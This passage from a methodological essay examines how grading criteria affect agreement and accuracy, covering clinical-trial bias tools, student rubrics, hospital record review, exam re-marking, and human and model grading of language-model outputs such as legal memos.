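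As with a pathologist's checklist, whether the guidelines made graders more accurate depends on whether the guidelines define the category. A social media company's guidelines define it if the company wants to find posts that break its own rules, but not if it wants to find posts that harm the people they target, because its policy could be mistaken about which posts do that.

Guidelines that contain a racial bias could raise agreement among annotators by spreading that bias. Röttger and colleagues cite research that gives some reason to worry about this. Annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and specially written instructions have reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without eliminating it. Röttger and colleagues do claim that written guidelines help here because outsiders can read them and object.

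They also argue that low agreement isn't always a fault. A researcher who wants to know how opinions about hateful language differ should ask for opinions and can treat a kappa of 0.20 as a finding. A company that wants one rule applied consistently should treat each disagreement as a sign that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. They criticize datasets whose creators never chose between these two aims.

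### A stepwise tool for judging trials

Since 2019, people who grade clinical trials have had a much more elaborate set of criteria, with less success. They grade trials for systematic reviews, which are papers that gather all the trials of a treatment and weigh their results together. Reviewers have to judge whether flaws in each trial could have distorted its result, and most use a tool from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces such reviews. Reviewers who used the first version, published in 2008, agreed only moderately with one another. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) describes the revised version, which was partly meant to improve agreement.

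RoB 2 divides possible flaws into five domains: how the researchers randomised patients, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, how they measured the outcome, and selective reporting of results. In each domain, the reviewer answers "signalling questions", which are meant to be reasonably factual, with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. An algorithm converts the answers into a proposed verdict for that domain of low risk of bias, some concerns, or high risk. The overall verdict is generally the worst of the five, though several domains with "some concerns" can add up to high risk.

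These are stepwise criteria in almost every respect. The exception is that reviewers may override the algorithm if they give a reason.

Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four people with substantial experience of systematic reviews independently apply the tool to one outcome from each of 70 trials. Kappa for their agreement on the overall verdict was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). Each assessment took 28 minutes on average.

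| Judgement | Kappa among four graders |
|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.45 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.30 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.22 |
| Departures from treatment, for the effect of adhering to it | 0.21 |
| Departures from treatment, for the effect of being assigned to it | 0.04 |
| Overall verdict | 0.16 |

Agreement was best on randomisation, where graders can often look up the answer in the trial report. It was close to chance on departures from treatment in trials that measured the effect of assigning patients to a treatment, whether or not they received it. The graders blamed the wording of the questions, the unfamiliar terms and their own poor knowledge of the medical subjects.

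The rule for the overall verdict compounds errors, as the fatty liver algorithm does, but it produces mostly false alarms instead of missed diagnoses, because an adverse verdict in one domain is enough to mark down the whole result. A reviewer who judges each domain correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will call a sound trial low risk only 59% of the time.

### From missing patients to a verdict

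Crocker, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane's revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, describe applying the tool to 860 results from 113 trials of services that help older people keep living at home. Their account of the missing-data domain, which has four questions, shows where a stepwise tool can involve judgement that is easy to miss.

1. Did the researchers have outcome data for nearly all participants? If so, the risk is low.
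2. If not, is there evidence that the gaps did not bias the result? If so, the risk is low.
3. If not, could a person's outcome have affected whether it went missing? If it couldn't, the risk is low.
4. If it could, is it likely that it did? If it isn't, the verdict is "some concerns". If it is, or if there is no information, the risk is high.

In a hypothetical trial with 200 people in each group, researchers score how independently everyone is living after a year. By then, 16 people (8%) in one group and 18 (9%) in the other have died or moved into care homes, and have no score.

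A reviewer first has to decide whether 91.5% is "nearly all". Crocker and colleagues found the guidance too vague on this, so they set a limit of 5% missing, which the trial exceeds with 8.5%. On the second question, they never accepted statistical corrections for missing data as sufficient evidence, because they doubted that researchers had measured everything relevant. The answer to the third question is yes, because people who die or enter a care home were probably becoming less independent.

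The fourth question decides between "some concerns" and high risk. Under the guidance, the answer is yes if the reported reasons for missing data are evidence of a link with the outcome, and death is such a reason. Crocker and colleagues first applied the guidance this way and rated almost every result as high risk, even where the losses were small and equal in the two groups. They thought this was unreasonable, so they added rules. They rated a result as high risk if more than 45% of the data were missing (a limit they call arbitrary), if the groups differed by more than 5% in the numbers or reasons, or if the trial report gave too little detail about the reasons. Below those limits, they rated results with good balance between the groups as "some concerns", which is the rating the invented trial would now receive.

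A team that allowed up to 10% missing data under "nearly all" would have stopped at the first question and rated the same trial low risk. Three careful teams could therefore agree on every fact in the trial report and still reach all three possible verdicts.

Crocker and colleagues had to make similar decisions in other domains. With little evidence to go on, they assumed that knowing which treatment they are having could affect people's answers to a questionnaire, but probably doesn't. They judged 72% of the results to be at high risk and 28% to raise some concerns. None was at low risk, although Sterne and colleagues had expected a low-risk rating to be readily achievable for a randomised trial. This is partly because it is hardly possible to hide which service older people are getting from them or from the staff who visit them.

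### Adding instructions to the instructions

If undefined terms are the problem, a review team can define them for its own subject before it starts. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, tested this in a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. Four graders first applied RoB 2 to five trials as a calibration exercise. The team then wrote instructions for answering each signalling question for this disease and treatment, and the graders used them on all 16 trials in the review.

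| | Trials | Kappa for the overall verdict | Minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the document | 5 | −0.15 | 168.5 |
| With the document | First 5 | 0.11 | 41 (average for all 16) |
| With the document | Other 11 | 0.42 | |

A kappa below zero means the graders agreed less often than chance would predict. With only five trials, the cause is probably very poor agreement plus bad luck, rather than graders systematically contradicting one another.

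The improvement from −0.15 to 0.42 doesn't reliably show how much the document helped. The first five trials were apparently the calibration trials, so the only comparison on the same material is between −0.15 and 0.11. Nobody graded the other 11 trials without the document. Those trials may have been easier, or the graders may have improved with practice. The document may also have worked better on fresh trials, where graders had no earlier verdict to defend.

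The document does seem to have saved time, although some of the saving must have come from practice. Crocker and colleagues also became faster with experience. The team spent about 40 hours on the calibration exercise and the writing. At 127.5 minutes saved per trial, one grader would need about 19 trials to recover those hours, while four graders working in parallel would need about five. Applying the tool takes considerable time, as Crocker and colleagues spent an average of 358 minutes of staff time on each trial, including two independent assessments and a meeting to settle differences.

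Neither study by Minozzi and colleagues had a reference standard, and one would be difficult to create. Sterne and colleagues define bias as a systematic departure from what a large, flawless randomised trial would find, and no such trial exists for most treatments.

### Are there too many steps?

Some experts think RoB 2 needs fewer instructions. In *Development of ROBUST-RCT* (BMJ, 2025), Wang, Keitz and colleagues argue that RoB 2's developers pursued rigour at the expense of simplicity, and may have made the tool less reliable. They object to algorithms with up to seven signalling questions, and to phrases such as "deviations from the intended intervention that arose because of the trial context". They think the tool is especially daunting for the inexperienced review team members who often do the grading.

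They had an interest in the argument because they were introducing a rival tool. Their tool has six core items. For each one, the reviewer first establishes what happened in the trial, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting, and then judges the resulting risk of bias.

Their user tests compared reviewers' answers with correct answers that two of the developers had agreed on beforehand, which is rare in this field. Fifteen junior reviewers each applied a draft to one of five deliberately difficult trials and explained their thinking aloud. Four of the first five got the item on intention-to-treat analysis wrong. In this analysis, researchers count every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the patient never took the treatment. The developers removed the item from the core list and reworded the one on missing data to cover part of the problem.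 The remaining reviewers then consistently assessed the core items correctly.

This is a sensible way to find a badly worded criterion, but part of the improvement came from no longer requiring the judgement that people got wrong. The interviews also involved only the new tool, so we can't tell from them whether reviewers would agree more, or make fewer mistakes, with it than with RoB 2.

A shorter form doesn't remove the difficult decisions either. *Assessing risk of bias in randomized trials* (Sterne, 2025), a presentation that compares the tools, describes the new tool's second step for blinding. If participants were not blinded, the reviewer has to judge how likely it is that this influenced the outcome. Crocker and colleagues had to make an assumption about essentially the same question when they used RoB 2. Fewer questions may reduce confusion about procedure, but reviewers will still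 disagree if they hold different views about how much patients' expectations affect the answers patients give.

### Marking student answers

Rubrics for student writing also combine many small judgements, but usually by adding them up. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) analysed marks for 631 short answers by German university students. The students searched the internet and then wrote up to about 300 words on one of eight tasks, four in economics and four in medicine. Between two and five trained graders marked each answer. Baumartz and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models could replace a grader, so they first measured how well the human graders agreed. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for missing marks and any number of graders.

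An alpha of about 0.67 is conventionally the lowest that counts as tentatively acceptable. In medicine, 32 of 72 criteria reached it. In economics, only five of 31 did. Three of those were versions of a preliminary check on whether the student had made a serious attempt, and two were total scores. The graders did not reach acceptable agreement on any of the 23 economics criteria that remain when all preliminary checks and totals are excluded.

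The medical graders were doctoral students and the economics graders were student assistants, so training may explain part of the difference. But the rubrics also contained different kinds of question. Most of the medical criteria were about whether an answer mentioned a particular diagnosis, symptom or treatment. For seven emergency measures a student might list for a climber with breathing trouble on Mount Everest, alpha ranged from 0.68 to 0.97. The economics graders had to judge whether an answer reached a clear conclusion (alpha 0.04 to 0.54, depending on the task) or argued coherently in economic terms (0.17 to 0.36).

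One criterion, coherence, appeared in all eight tasks, and graders scored each answer on it from 0 to 3. Alpha ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, below the acceptable level in both subjects. The medical graders were evidently no better than the others at judging coherence to a common standard. They did better overall because their rubric rarely required such judgements.

However, graders can still disagree on yes-or-no questions about content. Alpha was 0.12 for whether students had found the most likely diagnosis for a toddler's ear infection. Alpha can also be misleading when graders give all or most answers the same mark. It was 1 for three medical criteria, apparently because every answer got the same mark. For one criterion in a task about eye disease, graders were unanimous on 88.5% of answers, but alpha was slightly below zero because one of the two marks was so rare.

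### Why totals agree better than their parts

In the economics task about nudging people to save energy, the six criteria behind the total score had an average alpha of 0.31, while the total itself reached 0.65. This is what we should expect if some of the graders' errors cancel out. Suppose all the criteria reflect the same underlying quality, and a grader's error on one is independent of her error on another. If single criteria have reliability r, the average of k of them has reliability

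kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With six criteria at 0.31, the formula gives 0.73. The observed figure is somewhat lower, perhaps because a grader who is strict on one criterion tends to be strict on the next. RoB 2 differs because its overall verdict is that of the worst domain, so one stray judgement can determine the verdict instead of being diluted by averaging.

Answers from students who barely tried also raised the graders' agreement on total scores. If a grader decided that a student had not made a serious attempt, every other criterion automatically received the lowest mark. Some answers were blank, and graders will agree about a blank answer whatever the rubric, so a few of them raise any measure of agreement.

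Baumartz and colleagues suggest that totals may describe a student's overall performance better than single criteria do. That seems right, but a total can hide disagreements between graders. One grader may give a student credit for the first three of six criteria and another for the last three. Both would give a mark of three out of six, but they would give the student opposite advice about what to improve.

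All the graders in this study used the rubric, so the study can't show how much the rubric improved agreement. It also can't show whether the rubric improved accuracy, because the graders' marks had not been consolidated into a set of correct answers.

### Hospital records with and without criteria

*Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2010) compared overall judgement with explicit criteria on the same hospital records. Staff at nine English hospitals judged the care described in the records of 684 patients with heart failure or a chronic lung disease. Each reviewer first rated the care overall on a scale, then went through the record again with a list of more than 30 criteria derived from national guidelines. The score from the list was the percentage of criteria that the care had met.

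When two people from the same profession reviewed the same record, the intraclass correlation was 0.46 to 0.52 for overall judgements and 0.61 to 0.88 for the criteria. On the criteria, doctors had the highest correlation (0.88) and audit staff without clinical training had the lowest (0.61). When people from different professions reviewed the same record, the correlation for overall judgements was only 0.24 to 0.43. Their written comments suggest this was because doctors concentrated on technical aspects of treatment, nurses on the process of care, and audit staff on reporting the facts.

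The criteria had two advantages in this comparison besides being explicit. Reviewers always used them second, when they were looking again at a record they already knew. The criteria score was also an average of more than 30 answers, while the overall judgement was a single number. By the formula above, 35 criteria with a reliability of only 0.1 each would produce an average with a reliability of 0.80. The average can therefore be reliable even when reviewers agree poorly on almost every criterion.

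The two methods gave similar results on average, and neither was a good guide to how patients fared. In a second part of the study, doctors reviewed the records of 1,565 patients at 20 hospitals. Hospitals with lower death rates tended to have better scores, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The criteria also distinguished less between hospitals than overall judgements did, because nearly every hospital scored well on them.

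Hutchinson and colleagues point out that patients can do badly after good care and well after poor care, and that the available hospital statistics were probably too crude to reflect what was in the records. Twenty hospitals is also a small sample for detecting a relationship. These results don't show that the reviewers were inaccurate, but they leave us without outside evidence that the better agreement on the criteria came with better accuracy.

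### Agreement inside a pair and outside it

An experiment with 13 physicians tested whether discussion makes ratings of hospital records more reliable. The physicians reviewed the records of 95 patients who had developed dangerous laboratory results, such as abnormal potassium levels or signs of kidney failure. Working alone, each physician first rated how good the care had been and how far it had caused the problem. They then discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again.

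Several pairs reviewed the same records, so the researchers could compare a physician with her partner and with physicians from other discussions. The figures are reliabilities, where 1 is perfect.

| | Same pair, before → after | Different pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Did care cause the problem? | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Quality of care | 0.35 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

After talking, partners agreed much better with each other but hardly any better with anyone else. Each pair seems mostly to have reached its own compromise. If partners had found facts in the record that settled the matter, different pairs should have found the same facts and moved closer together.

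The physicians' ratings might have been more reliable without discussion. Before the discussions, the average of two partners' ratings would have had (1 + 0.46)/2, or 73%, of the variance of a single rating. The averages from two different pairs should therefore have correlated at about 0.36/0.73, or 0.49, for whether care had caused the problem. After discussion, the correlation was 0.40. For quality of care, the estimate is 0.21, compared with 0.17 after discussion. These rough calculations assume that all the physicians' ratings varied equally, but they suggest that an organisation could get more reliable ratings from two reviewers by averaging their independent ratings than by bringing them together for a discussion.

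Even before discussing a case, partners agreed better with each other than with outsiders, apparently because they had picked up each other's standards from earlier cases. A review team that measures agreement only among its own members could easily mistake this kind of agreement for reliability.

The same doubt applies to the cannabis review, whose graders used a document written by their own team. Its kappa of 0.42 measures agreement within that team, and another team might have written different rules. A test of the document would be to give it to four people outside the team. The hate speech experiment comes closer to such a test because its graders worked separately, using the same guidelines. They can't have reached their kappa of 0.78 by compromising in conversation, so they must have learned most of their shared convention from the written guidelines.

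### When only the losers ask for a re-mark

A second examiner usually re-marks an examination because a candidate who is unhappy with the grade has asked for it. Hardly anyone appeals against a pass, so re-marking can correct mistaken fails but not mistaken passes.

Suppose examiners grade 1,000 scripts as pass or fail, and each examiner is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Every candidate who fails asks for a re-mark, and the second examiner's verdict is final. Whether the re-marks make the grading more accurate depends on how many candidates deserved to pass.

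| Deserve to pass | Scripts re-marked | Wrong fails corrected | New wrong passes | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 128 | 32 | 80% → 89.6% |
| 50% | 500 | 80 | 80 | 80% → 80% |
| 20% | 680 | 32 | 128 | 80% → 70.4% |

In all three cases, the second examiners change 160 grades. Most of those changes are corrections when most candidates deserve to pass, but most are new mistakes when few do, because the second examiners then see many scripts that were rightly failed and pass a fifth of them. As with reviews of diagnoses, the number of changes alone doesn't show whether most were corrections or mistakes.

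Examiners could avoid the asymmetry by marking either every script or a random sample twice, whatever the first result. If each examiner's marks are typically off by 4 points and the errors are independent, the average of two marks will typically be off by about 2.8, regardless of how many candidates deserve to pass.

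## How much does the rubric matter when people grade the output of language models?

Developers of language models, programs that write text in response to an instruction, often ask people to grade what the models write. The outputs include chat replies, computer code and legal memos, and many have no answer key. Graders usually score each output with a rubric or use comparative judgement, in which they choose the better of two outputs. One rubric can serve every student who answers the same essay question, but people give language models a different instruction almost every time, so graders often need a separate rubric for each instruction.

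Suppose a tenant gives a language model her lease and asks it to write a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. An expert might write the following rubric for the letter.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the date on which the boiler failed | +3 |
| Cites the clause that makes the landlord responsible for heating | +2 |
| Sets a date by which the landlord must repair the boiler | +2 |
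| Fits on one page | +1 |
| Cites a clause that isn't in the lease | −3 each time |

Letter A gives the date, cites the right clause and fits on one page, but only asks for a repair "soon", so it scores 6 out of 8. Letter B meets the first three criteria, but it runs to two pages and cites one invented clause, so it scores 3 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 4 and loses to letter A. If the expert had set the penalty at 1 point, the letters would have tied at 6, and with no penalty letter B would have won by 7 to 6. A third letter could insult the landlord and still score 8 by meeting all four positive criteria, because none of the criteria covers tone.

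Even a grader who applies this rubric perfectly can choose the wrong letter, because its author decided what counts and by how much.

### Human-written and model-written rubrics

Writing a new rubric for every instruction takes a lot of expert time, so some developers have a language model write it. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much this reduces accuracy. They collected 1,147 pairs of outputs from public datasets, each labelled to show which output was better. They favoured pairs that could easily mislead a grader. In some, the worse output was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had neater formatting or sounded more confident.

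For each instruction, two annotators separately wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no criteria. They saw only the instruction, so they couldn't adapt the criteria to favour one of the two outputs. A senior reviewer then merged the rubrics, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on.

The researchers drew 100 of the pairs at random and recruited two people experienced in evaluating language software. Each chose the better output in every pair, once using the human-written rubric and once using a rubric written by Gemini, a Google language model. Gemini also judged the pairs.

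| Grader | Correct with human-written rubric | Correct with model-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

With the model-written rubrics, the graders did only 11 percentage points better than chance. The difference between the two kinds of rubric is too large to be explained by which 100 pairs the researchers happened to draw. But two graders are too few to show how much the effect varies from person to person, and the researchers report only their combined results. The graders also seem to have judged the same pairs with both kinds of rubric. Remembering some of their earlier choices would probably have made the two figures more alike, so memory is unlikely to explain the difference.

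The labels for which outputs were better appear to have come with the older datasets, while a separate team of nine annotators wrote the rubrics. If the same people had done both, the 92.0% might mostly measure how well the graders could reconstruct those people's opinions. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the two graders belonged to the team that wrote the rubrics. A grader who had helped to write them would understand them unusually well.

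The experiment compares human-written rubrics with model-written ones, and nobody graded the pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell how much the human-written rubrics helped. If the graders would have been right 60% of the time by overall judgement, the human-written rubrics added 32 points and the model-written ones made almost no difference. If they would have been right 85% of the time, the human-written rubrics added only 7 points and the model-written ones lowered accuracy by 24. The second case is a serious possibility, because Zhang and colleagues describe the labels as human preferences, so people had presumably identified the better outputs without these rubrics.

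The researchers did test language models without a rubric, and the seven models were right between 38.8% and 57.3% of the time. They were right between 46.7% and 60.4% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves, and between 73.4% and 85.3% with human-written ones. Some did worse than chance without a rubric, probably because so many of the bad outputs in the pairs were long or well formatted. Length and formatting may mislead people less, so we can't assume that a rubric would help them as much.

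### How a plausible rubric leads to the wrong answer

One instruction, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", left out the interest rate. The human-written rubric requires a good output to point out that information is missing, avoid calculating from guesses, and ask the user for what it needs. The model-written rubric requires correct arithmetic on whatever assumptions the output makes. One output asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3% and calculated the savings. A careful grader using the model-written rubric would choose the second output, which is wrong by the reference standard.

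Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria from five automatic methods with the human-written criteria for the same instructions. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human-written criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human-written criterion. Unmatched criteria may still be useful, because the comparison was strict and the people writing the human criteria could have missed something. But the generated criteria left out many of the requirements people considered essential.

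TICK, a method from 2024, had the lowest recovery rate. In TICK, a language model turns each instruction into a checklist and then uses the checklist to judge the outputs. On the pairs that Zhang and colleagues collected, TICK raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, from 40.2% to 45.2%, and that of DeepSeek-v3.2 from 38.8% to 50.4%. When the researchers used human-written criteria in the same procedure, with a Gemini model as the judge, accuracy was 83.0%. Checklists therefore seem to work, at least for model judges, if they contain the right criteria.

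Sampling more model-written rubrics was a poor substitute for human-written criteria. The Gemini model was right 75.4% of the time with two randomly selected human-written criteria and 85.3% with eight, but it stayed at about 57% when it could draw on up to 32 samples of model-written rubrics.

### Fifty-one lawyers and three levels of quality

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, compared rubric scores with comparative judgement in the same group of experts. They used 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. In one, the model had to revise an indemnification clause in a client's favour, and in another, draft questions for a first interview with a defendant. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Graders awarded points for substance, structure and style, and deducted them for invented facts, irrelevant material and other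 faults.

Good legal writing has no answer key, and the outcome of a lawsuit is a poor guide to quality because an excellent brief can lose on bad facts. So the researchers built differences in quality into the documents by having Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, write each one at three levels, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The level applied to six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and the handling of ambiguity.

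The researchers checked that the levels were distinguishable by asking another model, GPT-5.4, to choose between pairs of documents. It preferred excellent documents to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good to intermediate in 67. Some other ways of varying quality produced clearer differences, but the researchers didn't want the comparisons to be too easy.

The 51 lawyers who graded the documents had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Each alternated between the two methods from task to task. On one task, a lawyer scored an excellent, a good and an intermediate document with the rubric, without knowing which was which. On the next, she compared three such documents two at a time and picked a winner in each pair, with no ties allowed. She never used both methods on the same task, so she couldn't carry a verdict over from one to the other.

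| | Comparative judgement | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which a lawyer favoured the intended better document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For rubric scores, a pair counts as correct if the lawyer gave the better document the higher total, and as half correct if the totals were tied. Guessing would produce 50% under either method. The difference of 12.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6.

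Each task's rank correlation is based on the combined verdicts of all the lawyers who did it. It is 1 if the three levels come out in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders would average 0, so the order from rubric scores was only a little better than random.

Individual lawyers were right only 66.9% of the time, but their combined comparative judgements put 91% of the pairs of levels within a task in the intended order. That is close to what a majority vote would be expected to achieve. An average of 17 lawyers judged each pair, and if their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 93% of the time.

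The combined rubric scores put only 57% of the document pairs in the intended order. Every lawyer who scored a task used the same rubric, so if its criteria don't capture the difference between two documents, adding more lawyers won't make the average score reflect it.

Comparative judgement took less time partly because there were only three documents to rank. Three documents make three pairs, which take about 6 minutes to compare at the median speed, while scoring the three documents with the rubric takes 14 minutes. Ten documents make 45 pairs, which would take about 86 minutes to compare, while scoring all ten with the rubric would take 47 minutes. Comparing every pair stops being faster at about six documents, though graders can often get a reliable order from only some of the pairs.

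### Why most criteria made no difference

Yang and colleagues also compared the points that documents at different levels received on each positive criterion. About three quarters of these comparisons were ties.

Two documents are likely to tie on a criterion that nearly all documents meet or nearly all fail. Suppose documents earn a point for stating a filing deadline, and 85% of them do so at every level of quality. Two documents will tie about 75% of the time, because both state the deadline in 72% of pairs and neither does in 2%. An excellent memo may also explain what the client should do if she misses the deadline, but it still can't earn more than one point.

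Even when the points differed, they only weakly indicated which document was better. The excellent document received more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Compared with the good document, it received more in 13.3% and fewer in 11.1%. Totals over a dozen such criteria vary widely, but mostly for reasons other than the intended difference in quality.

Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% corresponded to at least one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A rubric that mainly covers completeness gives little credit for a more precise or more decisive analysis of the same points.

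Harvey's experts wrote the rubrics to grade legal work, not to separate these three levels. Rubrics written for this experiment might have done much better. But rubrics that simply restated the instructions for the six qualities as criteria would have had an unfair advantage, because the reference standard came from the same instructions. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the supplied rubrics than against rubrics in general.

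The researchers generated 50 versions of each document, so two lawyers rarely saw the same one. In the 206 cases where two lawyers scored the same version with the same rubric, the reliability of their scores was 0.442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate. So the lawyers agreed to some extent about how many points a document deserved, although the points hardly reflected its intended quality.

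With comparative judgement, two lawyers compared the same two documents in only three cases, so the researchers measured agreement on quality levels instead. When two lawyers compared the same levels on the same task, they favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. This is low, but two independent graders who are each right 66.9% of the time would agree on only about 56% of pairs.

### Longer documents and senior lawyers

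The excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the better document was the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Length could have influenced the lawyers, but they weren't simply choosing the longer document, or they would have been right 99.3% of the time.

To test this, the researchers asked some of the lawyers to judge new versions of pairs they had already seen. The excellent document stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one at greater length. For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. Twelve lawyers judged 300 such pairs. They had preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of the original pairs, but in only 43.7% of the new ones.

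Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length with a simple model. They assume that being longer helped the excellent document as much as being shorter later hurt it, and that nothing else changed. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, both in percentage points, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, and the excellent document would win 57.0% of the time if both were equally long. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share not due to length.

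The lawyers may have been right to prefer longer documents. An intermediate memo with three times as many words may contain more useful analysis, and so may no longer be the worse memo. But a lawyer in a hurry may take length as a sign of thoroughness without checking. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. We also can't compare the 57.0% directly with the rubrics' 54.2%, because the rubric scores came from the original documents, where extra length could have helped the better document earn points too.

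The results for the most experienced lawyers also cast doubt on the reference standard. Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice chose the intended better document in only 55.7% of pairs, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less. The second group had only three lawyers, so its figure could easily be due to chance, but lawyers with four to seven years of experience scored 74.3%. The senior lawyers may have read less carefully, or they may value something that the six qualities leave out, such as brevity, so some of their "errors" may have been sound judgements.

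### Two changes at once

The lawyers who used comparative judgement did better than those who used rubrics. This could be because they looked at two documents together or because they had no rubric. People may find it easier to say which of two memos is better than to give each one a mark. Or the rubrics may have directed the lawyers' attention away from strengths they would otherwise have noticed. Yang and colleagues consider both explanations and acknowledge that they can't tell from their study which is right.

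The people in the earlier experiment with human-written and model-written rubrics also chose between two outputs, but they had a rubric. Together, the two studies cover three of the four possible combinations.

| | Score each output separately | Choose between two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | Not tested | 66.9% (Yang and colleagues) |
| Rubric | 54.2% (Yang and colleagues) | 92.0% or 61.0% (Zhang and colleagues) |

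We can't compare the percentages across the two studies, because one used legal documents with constructed quality levels and the other used chat replies, code and other outputs with existing labels. But the table suggests a useful experiment, in which lawyers would give each document an overall mark out of 100 without a rubric, and also compare documents with the rubric beside them. The first task would show whether the rubric had made their marks less accurate, and the second whether it improved their choices.

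Yang and colleagues suggest studying this last combination in future work. It would suit a developer who needs to know which output is better and why. A preference alone doesn't show whether the rejected memo was careless, badly organised or too short.

### When each grader writes her own rubric

Experts may also disagree about what belongs in a rubric. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 615 questions about business school cases, each with a solution from the case's teaching materials. The researchers used language models to turn each solution into a checklist of equally weighted yes-or-no criteria and to score the outputs. To check the results, they asked three people with experience of grading business cases to grade the same ten outputs.

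Each grader read the question and the instructor's solution, wrote her own rubric, and only then saw and scored the output. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two graders' rubrics for the same question typically differed in length by 3.6 criteria. Two graders' scores were within ten percentage points of each other in 14 of 30 comparisons (46.7%). One output received scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

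The three graders had the same instructor's solution, so their disagreement must have come from turning it into different criteria, applying similar criteria differently, or both. If the graders had also used one another's rubrics to grade the outputs, the researchers could have measured how much each contributed.

The automated score was within ten points of a human score in 12 of 30 comparisons (40%). As Patel and colleagues point out, this is close to the rate among the graders themselves, but that rate is a low standard. A difference of two comparisons in such a small sample also means little either way.

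After finishing their own grading, the graders considered all the automated rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 96% of comparisons, they judged the automated rubric either closely aligned with their own or different but valid. But if two valid rubrics can give the same output very different scores, a score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing which rubric produced it. Experts' approval of a rubric is also weaker evidence than a test of whether it leads them to the right verdict.

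These model-written rubrics fared much better with people than those in the savings example, perhaps because the models in the business test were given an expert's solution to each question. In the other study, the models were given only the user's instruction and had to infer what a good answer would contain. The source of the criteria may therefore matter more than who phrases them. The evidence for this is thin, because the two studies used different tasks and the business graders only gave their opinion of the rubrics. Yang and colleagues consider it an open question whether rubrics derived from reference answers are as informative as expert-written ones in fields such as law, where experts may dispute the reference answers.

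### What the author of a rubric has to decide

A yes-or-no criterion is easy to score, but it discards differences of degree. To reward deeper analysis of a contract, a rubric writer can replace "discusses the termination clause" with three criteria: the memo identifies the clause, states what happens if the client uses it, and notes that it conflicts with another clause. A superficial memo might then earn one point and a thorough one three. But the rubric writer has to know about the conflict in advance to write the third criterion.

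A scale from 0 to 3 for depth of analysis would avoid that problem, but graders would have to agree on what each level means. The graders of German student answers failed to do this for coherence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no criteria may not suit very subjective tasks, such as creative writing.

More specific criteria should make graders agree more, but they can specify the wrong thing. One user asked for Java code that would convert every possible database query from one format to another. No program could realistically do this, and the human-written rubric required a good output to state this. The model-written rubric instead required a particular software library that the user hadn't mentioned.

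Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate how rigid each criterion was and how necessary it was to the user's request. It rated 13.7% of the model-written criteria as rigid but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human-written ones, so people were better at avoiding strict criteria that the request didn't need.

Whoever writes a rubric also has to decide how its criteria combine. The human-written rubrics in that study had no weights, so when two outputs met different criteria, the grader had to decide which ones mattered more. Language models using these rubrics sometimes weighed the criteria badly. A user who wanted a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback got one output with a fictional quarterback and another that wasn't a screenplay. The model wrote that both had failed the requirement for an NFL player, then chose the first because it met four of the five criteria. A rule that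 failing an essential requirement disqualifies an output would have prevented the model from treating that requirement as one point among five.

Deductions need similar care because a longer output gives graders more to penalise. When GPT-5.4 applied the legal rubrics, the average positive score rose with quality, from 9.4 for intermediate documents to 9.9 for good ones and 10.3 for excellent ones. But the average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which put the excellent documents last. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's scores ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the deductions made little difference for the lawyers, so the penalties don't explain why their rubric scores did so badly.

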